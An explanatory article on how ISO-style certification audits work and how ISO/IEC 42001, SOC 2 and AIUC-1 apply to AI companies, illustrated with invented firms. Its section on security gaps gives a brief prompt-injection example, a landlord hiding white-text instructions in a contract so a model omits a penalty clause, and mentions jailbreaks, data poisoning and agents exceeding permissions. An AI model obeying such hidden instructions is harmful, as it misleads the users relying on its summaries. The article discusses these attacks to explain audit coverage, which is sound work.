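# ISO-style certification audits and AI security: how the two-stage model works and what it can show

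## How a two-stage certification audit works

In management-system certification, an independent firm called a certification body audits how an organisation controls some part of its work, such as product quality or information security. If the organisation meets a published standard, the firm issues a certificate. Most of the standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), as with ISO/IEC 27001. ISO does not certify organisations itself. The certification body examines an organisation in two stages, then returns every year for as long as the organisation keeps the certificate.

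A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and review routines an organisation uses to control something, such as information security. An information security system might include a rule on who may open the customer database, a named person who grants access, a log of each grant, and a regular meeting where managers review what went wrong. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for such systems, and certification schemes for AI companies borrow heavily from it. Clauses 4 to 10 set out how the system must run. Annex A lists controls, which are measures that reduce a risk, such as access review or encryption. Each company chooses its controls based on its own risk assessment and records the choice, with reasons, in a Statement of Applicability, so two certified companies can have rather different sets of controls.

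A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for the audit itself. It binds certification bodies, not their clients, and applies to all kinds of management systems, including those for AI under ISO/IEC 42001. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) is a national adoption identical to the international text, and it specifies each step from application to renewal.

The current edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 is more than eleven years old. ISO (2015) lists it as current and last confirmed in 2020; the same entry marks a review as closed but gives no newer result. When an earlier ballot confirmed the standard for five more years, the British accreditation body UKAS welcomed this, because a full revision would have forced certification bodies to rework their processes and retrain their auditors. In July 2026 the Japanese Standards Association briefed its members on the ISO committee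 responsible for these rules. The revisions described in detail in JSA's *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026) concern related standards, including those for inspection bodies and for certifiers of persons. However, UKAS advertised a discussion of "forthcoming changes to ISO/IEC 17021-1" as part of its *ISO 14001:2026 Revisions Webinar*. The webinar was about the environmental standard ISO 14001, so the phrase may be a mistake, but a revision could also be coming.

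### The chain from accreditation body to buyer

Buyers can seldom judge the certification body that issued a certificate, so a higher body accredits it by examining it and formally recognising it as competent and impartial. UKAS does this in Britain, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does it in the United States. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explanatory article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a chain of trust in which ANAB assesses certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the accredited bodies audit companies against standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, and customers and regulators accept the resulting certificates. For bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, ISO (2024) supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 27006-1.

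National recognition would be of limited use to a company that sells abroad, so accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work. The International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation used to manage this together. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a single organisation replaced both on 1 January 2026. It was called the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated until April, when it shortened its name (Global ACI, 2026).

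Assessors from the accreditation body study how a certification body selects, trains and supervises its auditors. They may observe an audit, but only the certification body audits the client company. The buyer ordinarily does no examination of its own. A firm can also sell audits and certificates without accreditation, but then the buyer has little evidence of the firm's competence beyond the firm's own word.

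The certificate covers the management system. Product certification is separate, and its certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which JSA reports is under revision. A product certifier checks whether a smoke alarm meets its specification, while a management-system auditor checks whether the manufacturer has suitable routines and follows them. The results can differ because a well-run company can still release a faulty design.

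ISO/IEC 17021-1 has several rules to stop companies from presenting certification of their management system as certification of their products or services. A certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging. It may print a statement there that it has a certified management system, provided the statement names the company, the type of system, the standard and the certification body, and does not imply that the product is certified. The restriction also covers services, so a software firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may not advertise its software as certified secure.

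### Application and stage 1

Larkfield, an invented company with eighty staff, sells an online tool for searching legal contracts. Some customers have started asking for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and in January 2026 Larkfield applies to an accredited certification body.

Larkfield has to state on the application form the scope it wants, meaning the sites, activities and systems the certificate will cover. It also describes its staff and processes, lists the outsourced work that affects conformity, and discloses whether a consultant helped to build the management system and, if so, who. Larkfield asks for a scope of "the hosted search service, operated from Leeds" and leaves out a small research team in Lisbon. This is allowed, but the certificate must describe the scope without misleading or ambiguous wording, and Larkfield may not imply that it covers the Lisbon team.

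The certification body checks that it has auditors who understand this kind of business, then accepts the application or declines it with reasons. If it accepts, it calculates how much audit time the client needs, records why, and draws up a three-year audit programme. Larkfield learns the auditors' names early enough to object to one of them, and the two sides agree the dates in advance.

Stage 1, on 9 and 10 March 2026, is an audit of documents, scope and readiness. The auditor reads the policies, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, talks to staff to find out how well they understand the standard, and checks that Larkfield is planning and carrying out its own internal audits and management reviews. Tamura (2025), a manager at the certification body Schellman, explains in *A Breakdown of the ISO 27001 Certification Process* that auditors check later whether the controls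 work in practice. In Stage 1, the auditor looks for "areas of concern", places where the company lacks objective evidence that it meets ISO/IEC 27001.

An area of concern is a warning that the auditors could record a nonconformity, meaning a requirement the organisation fails to meet, at stage 2 if nothing changes. It carries no grade. Larkfield receives two areas of concern. Its internal audit did not cover the customer support team, and its Statement of Applicability excludes the controls on suppliers even though the whole service runs on rented cloud servers. The auditor records both in writing but does not need to produce a full audit report at this stage.

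Larkfield has its first chance to fix the areas of concern between stage 1 and stage 2. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no minimum or maximum for this interval and requires only that the certification body take into account the time the client needs to resolve them. Remediation at this point is informal, so Larkfield does not have to analyse causes or submit a plan for approval. It extends the internal audit to the support team, adds the supplier controls to the Statement of Applicability, and starts to apply them. At stage 2, the auditors will treat anything still missing as a nonconformity. If stage 1 had gone badly, the certification body could have postponed or cancelled stage 2. If Larkfield had reorganised its management system in the meantime, the certification body would have had to consider repeating all or part of stage 1.

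A company has good reason to use this interval well. A gap that it closes before stage 2 never becomes a graded finding.

### Stage 2 and the grading of findings

The auditors return ten weeks later, from 18 to 21 May 2026, to judge whether Larkfield has put its management system into practice and whether the system is effective. They have to gather evidence on every requirement of ISO/IEC 27001, and on how Larkfield measures its performance against its own objectives, controls its daily operations and follows up its internal audits. According to Tamura, they also review the operation of the controls that Larkfield has declared in its Statement of Applicability.

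The auditors interview people, watch processes and read records. Stage 2 must take place at the client's sites, but for a company whose working premises are largely electronic, "on-site" can include remote access to those systems. JSA notes that remote auditing has spread quickly. ISO published separate guidance on it in 2024. The auditors also consider whether the management system can keep the company within the law, but a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

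Auditors examine only a sample of the records. Because sampling leaves some uncertainty about everything they did not look at, they must tell the client at the closing meeting, and again in the report, that they sampled.

At Larkfield, the auditors ask for the personnel files of ten people who left in the past year and compare them with the list of active accounts. Three of the ten can still log in to the servers that hold customers' contracts. Larkfield's procedure requires a review of access rights every quarter, but the company can produce a record of only one. In a separate sample of twelve recent recruits, two have no record of the security training that company policy requires within thirty days of joining.

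The auditors have to grade both findings. In the Standards Malaysia text, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Significant doubt about whether effective process control is in place can justify a major grade, as can several minor findings about the same requirement that together amount to a systemic failure. Larkfield's open accounts are major because the routine that should have caught them had mostly not run, and because keeping outsiders away from customers' contracts is nearly the whole purpose of the system. The missing training records are minor because ten of the twelve recruits had the training on time, which shows that the process works.

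The definitions leave room for judgement. A different team might have looked at the same three accounts, found four completed access reviews, and settled on a minor finding. Auditors may note "opportunities for improvement", which the client is free to ignore, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars them from recording a nonconformity under that heading. If Larkfield disputes a finding and cannot reach agreement with the auditors, the disagreement is recorded.

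### Why the auditors may not advise

The written finding on the open accounts cites the requirement and the evidence. It leaves out why the accounts stayed open and what Larkfield should do about them, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids auditors to suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. An experienced auditor could probably identify the cause quickly, and clients sometimes find the omission frustrating.

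The reason for the ban is what the standard calls a self-review threat. If the auditor designs a remedy in June, the same firm has to judge its own work in September. The ban therefore extends beyond the audit itself. A certification body may not offer management-system consultancy to anyone, which includes writing manuals or procedures and giving specific advice on how to set up a system. It may not perform internal audits for the clients it certifies. If it has carried out internal audits for a company, or if a related consultancy has advised that company, the accepted safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying it. An individual who has advised a client should stay off its audits for the same period. A certification body also may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant.

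Auditors may still explain what a requirement means, clarify a finding, or teach a general course, as long as they do not tailor the content to the client.

None of this removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which is that the client pays the certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges this as a potential threat to impartiality. It requires the certification body to identify such threats, document how it limits them, and consult interested parties about them, under the oversight of an accreditation body.

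### Corrective action and the certification decision

Larkfield's second chance to remediate begins at the closing meeting on 21 May and, unlike the first, has formal conditions. For each nonconformity, the company must analyse the cause and, within an agreed time, describe both a correction and a corrective action. A correction fixes the instance the auditors found, while a corrective action addresses the cause so that the problem does not recur.

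As a correction, Larkfield disables the three open accounts, which takes an afternoon. The accounts had stayed open because the personnel department told the office manager about departures but never told the engineers who run the servers. As corrective action, Larkfield links the personnel database to the account system, so that an account closes on its owner's last day, and puts the quarterly access review on the chief engineer's calendar. It also carries out the overdue review.

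Because the finding is major, the certification body must review, accept and verify the correction and the corrective action before anyone can grant the certificate. It may do this from documents or, where necessary, by another visit. If it cannot verify the work within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must conduct another stage 2 before it can recommend certification. For Larkfield, that deadline is 21 November 2026. The company sends its evidence in August, including the list of accounts that closed automatically over the summer, and the certification body accepts it on 4 September.

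The missing training records call for much less. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires only that the certification body review and accept the company's plan for correction and corrective action. Practice can be somewhat stricter. Tamura describes a procedure in which the company must also show that it has corrected the instance itself before it receives the certificate, but can prove the lasting remedy later. Under either procedure, the finding is still open when the certificate is issued, and the auditors close it at the next surveillance audit.

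This leniency follows from the definition of a minor nonconformity. A fault that does not affect the system's capability is no reason to withhold a certificate about that capability. The leniency also has a practical reason. Larkfield plans to have the personnel database send a reminder to each recruit's manager, and nobody can tell whether the reminders work until a fair number of recruits have joined. The drawback is that a buyer may see a valid certificate while known faults remain unrepaired.

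The auditors submit their report with a recommendation, and a person or committee that took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. Before granting it, they must confirm that the information is sufficient for the scope and that the certification body has verified the work on major findings and accepted the plans for minor ones. Larkfield's certificate dates from 18 September 2026 and runs for three years.

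### Surveillance and recertification

The certification body returns during the certificate's three-year term because the certificate would soon lose its value without further checks. It must carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, except the year of recertification, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Because the twelve months run from the decision rather than from stage 2, a minor finding can stay open for more than a year. Larkfield's surveillance audit begins on 16 August 2027, well within the limit, when the finding on training records is almost fifteen months old. The auditors check the records of a sample of the past year's recruits, find them all in place, and close the finding.

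Surveillance audits are shorter than stage 2 and need not cover the full system. Each one covers certain subjects, including internal audits, complaint handling, action on earlier findings, and changes in the company. In the ISO/IEC 27001 audits that Tamura describes, the auditors go through clauses 4 to 10 each year but test only a sample of the Annex A controls. If the audit team leader reaches a positive conclusion, the certification body may keep the certificate in force without a separate review, unless there is a major nonconformity or other ground for suspension.

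Between visits, Larkfield has a contractual duty to tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect its ability to meet ISO/IEC 27001, such as new owners, the departure of key technical staff or a major change to its processes. The certification body can respond with a short-notice or unannounced audit, and it can also use one to investigate a complaint. If a client persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or refuses a scheduled audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which is then temporarily invalid. Suspensions seldom exceed six months. If the client still has not resolved the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

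Recertification takes place in the third year and covers the whole system again, as well as its record over the cycle. It may require a stage 1 if the company or its circumstances have changed significantly. Larkfield's certificate expires on 17 September 2029, so it schedules the audit for June, which leaves the summer for corrective action. Larkfield must fix any major finding and have the fix verified before the expiry date. If it misses that date, the certification body can restore the certificate within six months of expiry, once the outstanding work is complete. After that, Larkfield needs at least a new stage 2.

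### The report, the certificate and SOC 2

The report of each full audit contains the findings and the evidence for them, a statement on the conformity and effectiveness of the management system, any unresolved issues, the auditors' recommendation, and the disclaimer about sampling. The certification body owns the report and gives it to the client. It may not show the report to a third party without the client's written consent, unless the law or an arrangement such as its contract with the accreditation body provides for disclosure. ISO/IEC 17021-1 justifies this secrecy on the grounds that auditors need to see confidential material and would see less of it if the client feared publication.

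The certificate contains much less information. It identifies the company and its location, the standard and its edition, the scope, the dates of issue and expiry, and the certification body. It does not have to include the number or grade of the findings. Larkfield's customers will therefore not learn from the certificate that three former employees could once open their contracts, or that a finding on training was still open in the autumn of 2026. They can ask the certification body to confirm the certificate's validity and scope, and the body must normally answer. They have to ask Larkfield for anything else, and Larkfield may refuse.

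Companies that sell software to American customers are often asked for a SOC 2 report in addition to, or instead of, ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Tamura mentions SOC 2 as an alternative for companies that find ISO/IEC 27001 too demanding, and notes that some of the controls overlap. The procedure differs because SOC 2 is an attestation engagement under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and asserts that its controls are suitable. An independent accountant examines that assertion against published criteria for security and, if the company wishes, for related matters such as availability or privacy, and gives an opinion. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

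In a type 2 report, the accountant lists the tests and their results, including any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not operate as described. If the exceptions are serious enough, the accountant qualifies the opinion. The company can fix the fault and explain itself in writing, but the exception stays in the report for that period. This procedure has no stage 1 or stage 2, no division of findings into major and minor, and no certificate valid for three years. Customers generally receive the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If Larkfield had chosen a type 2 examination and the accountant had drawn the same ten names, its customers could have read about the three open accounts.

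## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages its AI

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 extends the two-stage audit to artificial intelligence. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 as the first international standard for AI management systems. Any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can apply for certification, even if it only buys a product that contains a model. Certification is voluntary, but large customers can require it. According to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025), Microsoft requires it of some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

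The requirements affect companies differently. Suppose Larkfield, the invented contract-search firm, adds a feature that summarises contracts. Larkfield trains no models itself and rents a language model from Tarnbrook, another invented company, which trains models and sells access to them.

### What clauses 4 to 10 require

The clauses follow the same order as those of ISO/IEC 27001. Under clause 4, a company sets the scope of its management system and determines its role in relation to the AI systems within that scope. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), a certification body's handbook for clients, defines the main roles. A producer designs, develops, tests and deploys AI systems, a provider supplies products or services that use them, and a customer uses what a provider supplies. Tarnbrook is a producer and a provider. Larkfield is Tarnbrook's customer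 and also a provider, because it sells law firms a product that contains a model.

Clause 5 makes top management accountable for the AI management system. Managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 7 requires them to provide the necessary people, skills and documents.

Most of the material specific to AI is in clause 6. The company must assess the risks its AI poses to its own objectives and decide how to treat them. It must also do an AI system impact assessment, which covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. If Larkfield's tool leaves a termination clause out of a summary, the risk assessment would cover the angry customer, and the impact assessment would cover the tenant who may lose a home as a result. ISOQAR advises companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to compare the results with thresholds set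 in advance.

Clause 8 requires the company to carry out these plans and to repeat the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes. Clause 9 covers measurement, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 covers correcting nonconformities and their causes.

No clause specifies how often a model may give a wrong answer or what it must refuse to do, so Tarnbrook sets its own criteria for release. The auditors can object that the criteria don't match the risks, but they have no common pass mark to apply.

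### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Sigman. The table gives examples of evidence the two invented companies might show for each group of controls.

| Subject of the controls | Tarnbrook, which trains models | Larkfield, which rents one |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Approved policy on releasing models | Approved policy on what the tool may do |
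| Roles and reporting of concerns | A named person who can stop a release | A named owner of the summary feature |
| Resources | Inventory of datasets, tools and computing clusters | Record of the rented model and its version |
| Impact assessment | Assessment of each model's effects on users and society | Assessment of the harm from a wrong summary |
| System life cycle | Design records, test reports, release approvals, event logs | Acceptance tests on sample contracts, event logs |
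| Data | Origin, licences and quality checks of training data | Little, unless it adapts the model with its own data |
| Information for users and others | Model documentation, plan for incident notices | Notice of the tool's limits, a way to report errors |
| Use of AI | Rules for staff who work with the models | Instructions on intended use and human checking |
| Suppliers and customers | Contracts with data vendors and cloud hosts | Contract with Tarnbrook, review of model updates |

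A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. As under ISO/IEC 27001, it justifies its choice in a Statement of Applicability. It checks its chosen controls against Annex A for anything it has overlooked, and may add controls of its own. Larkfield could reasonably exclude the control on preparing training data, but Tarnbrook would struggle to justify doing so.

The scope is just as flexible. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, confirms that the "organisation" seeking certification can be a single department. One of ISOQAR's model scope statements covers a company only as the user of one hosted platform, which checks sales and marketing data for one group of managers. A certificate with that scope would be valid but would give no information about AI elsewhere in the company.

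ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certifiers, limits how far a company can narrow the scope of its certification. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check how the company handles connections to services outside the scope, such as rented servers. Larkfield could leave out its payroll software, but if the scope covered the summary feature, it would also have to cover the model that writes the summaries.

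### What auditors examine

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, compares the process rules of ISO/IEC 42006 with those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. At stage 1, the auditors obtain the management system's design documents and study the risk assessment, the AI policy and the company's readiness. They must write a report, which the certification body reviews before stage 2. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is less formal about this step.

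According to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's note to clients, stage 1 usually takes two days. LRQA's auditors read documents, interview senior managers about the system's purpose, and check that the chosen controls address the risks. At Tarnbrook, they might notice that the risk assessment was written before the company's models could run code on a customer's computer. At Larkfield, they might ask why the impact assessment considers the law firms that buy the tool but not the firms' clients.

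Before the audit, the client also has to declare any relevant information it will withhold as confidential, which may include source code and raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can audit adequately without that information. If it cannot, the audit cannot start until the two sides agree on access. Tarnbrook can therefore withhold its training code and still be certified, provided the certification body is satisfied with other evidence.

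According to the NABCB checklist, auditors must confirm in Stage 2 that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures, and that it has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for.

Suppose Tarnbrook released eleven models in the past year. The auditors choose four and ask for the test plan, results and approval for each. One model failed a criterion that Tarnbrook's own procedure requires models to meet before release, and nobody recorded an exception. This is a nonconformity even if the model never caused harm. At Larkfield, the auditors pick the date in May when Tarnbrook replaced the rented model with a newer version. Larkfield's procedure requires new acceptance tests after such a change, but its latest results are from February.

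In both cases the auditors compare a record with a rule and do not need to run the model. LRQA does list "functional testing" among its stage 2 activities, with samples that take account of the number of AI products on the market or the number of users. However, the items it lists for testing are documentation requirements, controls, committees, risk assessment, reporting and complaint handling. An auditor might submit a test complaint to see whether anyone answers, but that does not test whether the model can be made to produce something dangerous.

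Surveillance audits are narrower. Sigman describes annual reviews that concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls, while LRQA normally visits every six months. The surveillance report must identify the current version of the Statement of Applicability, significant changes since the last audit, and the resolution of earlier findings. Because a developer may release several models between visits, much depends on whether it follows its own change procedure when no auditor is present.

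The AIQI Consortium says a newly formed organisation may be able to be certified before it is fully operational, if it can show evidence of suitable procedures and governance. Such a company has few records for auditors to sample, so its first certificate would justify much less confidence than one issued after a year of releases and repairs.

### The security requirements and what they omit

Several requirements relate directly to security. The risk assessment should identify ways an attacker could misuse or damage the AI system. The supplier control requires a process to ensure that bought-in models, data and services fit the company's approach to responsible AI. Another control requires the company to divide responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers. If Tarnbrook's model leaks a contract, for example, Larkfield should already know who investigates and who informs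 the law firm.

The company must decide which phases of the system's life cycle to log, and must keep event logs at least while the system is in use. It also has to monitor the system's operation and performance, provide for repairs and updates, and plan how to tell users about incidents. Without logs, Larkfield could not find out which summaries came from a faulty version of the model, and without a plan it might spend the first day of an incident deciding whom to call.

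Yet no clause or Annex A control mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. For example, a landlord could use white text in a contract to tell the model to leave the penalty clause out of any summary. Larkfield's auditors would look for a control against this only if Larkfield had identified the risk, or if the auditors knew enough to ask why it had not.

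The same is true of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), poisoned training data, AI agents that exceed their permissions, and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Guidance attached to the standard mentions threats of this kind, such as data poisoning, but a company can conform without following the guidance. The requirement to define measures for verifying and validating a system lets the company choose the tests. A careful developer would include adversarial testing, but a company could test only for accuracy on ordinary inputs.

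A standard can specify controls in more detail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) direct auditors to confirm that a model developer tests for evasion, extraction, poisoning and misuse, and regularly red-teams its models with hostile prompts. They also direct auditors to verify that the developer signs the model weights and controls their versions, and to compare its list of models with its training logs, so that it cannot keep a model out of the sample by leaving it off the list. Even under these guidelines, auditors mostly inspect the developer's tests rather than attack the model themselves, but a developer that had never run such tests would have no results to show them.

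### Why companies add ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers security alongside fairness, transparency and safety, while ISO/IEC 27001 covers security in more depth. Sigman contrasts the AI standard's controls on data governance, bias and human oversight with the security standard's controls on access, encryption, networks and daily operations. Tarnbrook would rely mainly on ISO/IEC 27001 to decide who may copy its model weights, and on ISO/IEC 42001 to decide who may approve a model for release.

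Implementing ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 together also saves money. The two standards share a clause structure, so one internal audit programme and one management review can serve both systems, and a certification body may combine the external audits if the AI-specific elements remain identifiable in the report. The AIQI Consortium points out that companies with neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the quality standard ISO 9001 may lack regular reviews and formal risk management altogether. *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, by the software vendor SureCloud, gives 90 days as a realistic preparation time for a company with ISO/IEC 27001 governance in place, and four to six months for one starting from scratch. Vendors have a reason to make the work sound quick, but it is plausible that existing governance shortens it.

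Combining the two standards still leaves gaps. ISO/IEC 27001 does not name prompt injection either, and the two certificates can have different scopes. If Tarnbrook's security certificate covered its sales platform but not its training cluster, the AI certificate would not make up for that omission.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Auditors' competence matters a good deal because so much depends on whether they notice a missing risk. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of AI management systems. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also have 24 hours of relevant training and audit experience from the last five years, spanning either ten audit days or three full management-system audits.

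Every auditor needs some knowledge of AI, and the team as a whole must cover machine learning methods, software development, risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. It needs knowledge of information security "if applicable". The requirements do not include experience in attacking AI systems.

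One year of AI experience is not much for someone who has to judge a frontier developer's risk assessment, although technical experts can assist the team. There were presumably few experienced auditors when ISO wrote the rules. Until the end of 2027, prospective team leaders can substitute participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits for the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise expected.

ISO/IEC 42006 also tightens the rules on independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not outsource the audit. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

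Audit time starts from the number of people who work on AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives auditor days by headcount and role, and attributes the figures to ISO/IEC 42006. Part-time staff and contractors count as fractions of a full-time post. At Larkfield, six people work full-time on the summary feature, ten spend two days a week on it, and three contractors spend three days a week. The calculation is:

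6 + (10 × 2/5) + (3 × 3/5) = 11.8, or about 12 people.

For 11 to 15 people, the table gives 4 auditor days for a provider and 8 for a client with multiple roles. Larkfield is both a provider and a customer, so it would need 8, but Sensiba notes that organisations can also estimate from the more demanding single role, which would reduce the estimate to 4. Tarnbrook, with 150 people in scope, would need 13 days as a producer or 17.5 with multiple roles.

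The certification body then adjusts the base time. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, applies percentage modifiers for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and third-party arrangements. For illustration, modifiers totalling 20 per cent would raise Tarnbrook's 17.5 days to 21. Surveillance takes about a third of the initial time, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. For Tarnbrook, that would be roughly six days a year before modifiers.

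These audits are short for how much they cover. If the auditors spent all 64 working hours of Larkfield's 8 days on the 38 controls, and none on the clauses, meetings or report, they would have about 100 minutes per control. Headcount is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a small team can run a model that millions of people use, and the modifiers can only partly correct for this.

### Who holds a certificate

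Several large technology companies have announced certification, usually for particular products or services. Amazon Web Services announced it in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and for Amazon Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings. Red Hat announced a certificate for one product, OpenShift AI. Menhinick and Faini (2026) describe a broader scope, Oracle's "AI services portfolio", in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)*.

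The frontier AI developer Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, issued it. Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing AI risks, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's elements. Schellman's audit can support the claim that Anthropic has a process for testing its models, but not that the models passed any particular test.

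Anthropic's announcement refers readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. Its help page on certifications lists ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API; consumer products have a separate page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025 but no scope statement. A buyer who wants to know which models and activities the auditors covered needs the certificate.

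OpenAI states that it maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its "consumer and business AI products and models". This is wider than the scope it gives for its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers the systems supporting its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, has columns for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. The overview in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 either. Buyers should therefore ask OpenAI for the certificate and check its certifier, date and exact scope.

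AWS and Anthropic announced their certificates before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules on auditors' experience and audit time. Accreditation was already possible under ISO/IEC 17021-1, but not every early claim of certification was backed by it. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had appeared.

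### The case for certifying AI management

Supporters argue that certification turns good intentions into routine work. Oracle, which helped develop ISO/IEC 42001, says companies need a repeatable management system instead of "a series of ad hoc checklists". NSAI similarly argues for managing risk systematically throughout an AI system's life, with defined responsibilities and links to the company's existing risk and compliance functions. Both have a commercial interest, Oracle as a certified vendor and NSAI as a certifier, but the mechanism they describe is easy to follow.

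In practice, the first step is to name an owner. Before Larkfield prepared for certification, its engineers and legal team might each have assumed that the other checked the summaries. An auditor who asks both teams who does the checking will find the gap within an hour. Once Larkfield names an owner, that person has the authority to switch the feature off and must explain any decision to leave it running.

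Records matter most after something has gone wrong. If a law firm complains in October about a lease summary from June, Larkfield can look up which version of the model produced it, who approved that version, and what the acceptance tests found. It may discover that its tests never included leases. Without these records, it could correct that summary but would have little chance of finding others with the same fault.

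Correction is the strongest part of the case, because an outsider checks it. Larkfield could assign owners and keep logs without paying a certification body, as plenty of companies do, but internal reviews are easy to postpone when a product launch is late. An auditor visits a certified company on an agreed date to check what it did about last year's findings, and the company can lose its certificate if it keeps failing to deal with them.

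## Schemes that also examine the AI system: AIUC-1 and the EU AI Act

Auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 compare a company's records with its rules and don't have to run the model. Two other schemes examine the AI system itself. AIUC-1 is a private American standard for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions such as searching files or sending email. An agent must undergo simulated attacks before its maker receives the certificate and every few months afterwards. The EU AI Act is a law that requires an outside body to examine the technical documentation for a small group of high-risk systems and, if necessary, test the systems.

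The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, wrote and owns AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Insurance Journal, 2025) and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The society domain covers uses that could harm the public, such as help with cyberattacks.

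### From scoping to certificate

Suppose Larkfield, the invented contract-search firm, builds an agent that reads its clients' contracts and emails the other party when a notice falls due. Law firms like the idea but worry about what the agent might send, so Larkfield applies for AIUC-1 certification. Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard, says in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that certification takes most companies four to eight weeks.

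Larkfield first decides which agent to submit. Schellman advises starting with the one that has the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if it fails. But the vendor makes the choice, and Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". Larkfield could submit a version that drafts emails but cannot send them. The certificate would be accurate for that version, but it would be of little use to a law firm that had bought the version that can send emails.

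AIUC's staff then carry out a gap assessment. They collect Larkfield's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures. They find that nothing limits how many emails the agent can send in an hour and that its logs don't record which contracts it opened. Next, AIUC helps Larkfield close the gaps, which can mean rewriting policies as well as changing the software.

After remediation, AIUC attacks the agent. The outside auditor then carries out the full audit and determines whether Larkfield conforms to the standard. Sensiba, another AIUC-1 auditor, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs. This evidence is closer to the product than most of the evidence in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The auditor sends its material to AIUC, which reviews it and issues the certificate.

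| Step | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Vendor picks the agent, its tools and its deployment | Company sets the limits of its management system, and the certification body checks them |
| First review | AIUC looks for gaps in policies and safeguards | Stage 1: certification body checks documents and readiness, usually in one or two days |
| Remediation | AIUC helps to close the gaps | Company closes them without the auditors' advice, usually in 4 to 12 weeks |
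| Adversarial testing | AIUC runs attack scenarios against the agent | No required counterpart |
| Final audit | Outside auditor reviews evidence, including code and logs | Stage 2: certification body samples records and interviews staff |
| Report and decision | Auditor reports, AIUC issues the certificate | Auditors report, someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides |
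| Validity | 12 months | Three years |
| Follow-up | Technical tests at least every three months, new audit each year | Surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year |
| Approval of the auditor | AIUC | An accreditation body such as ANAB |

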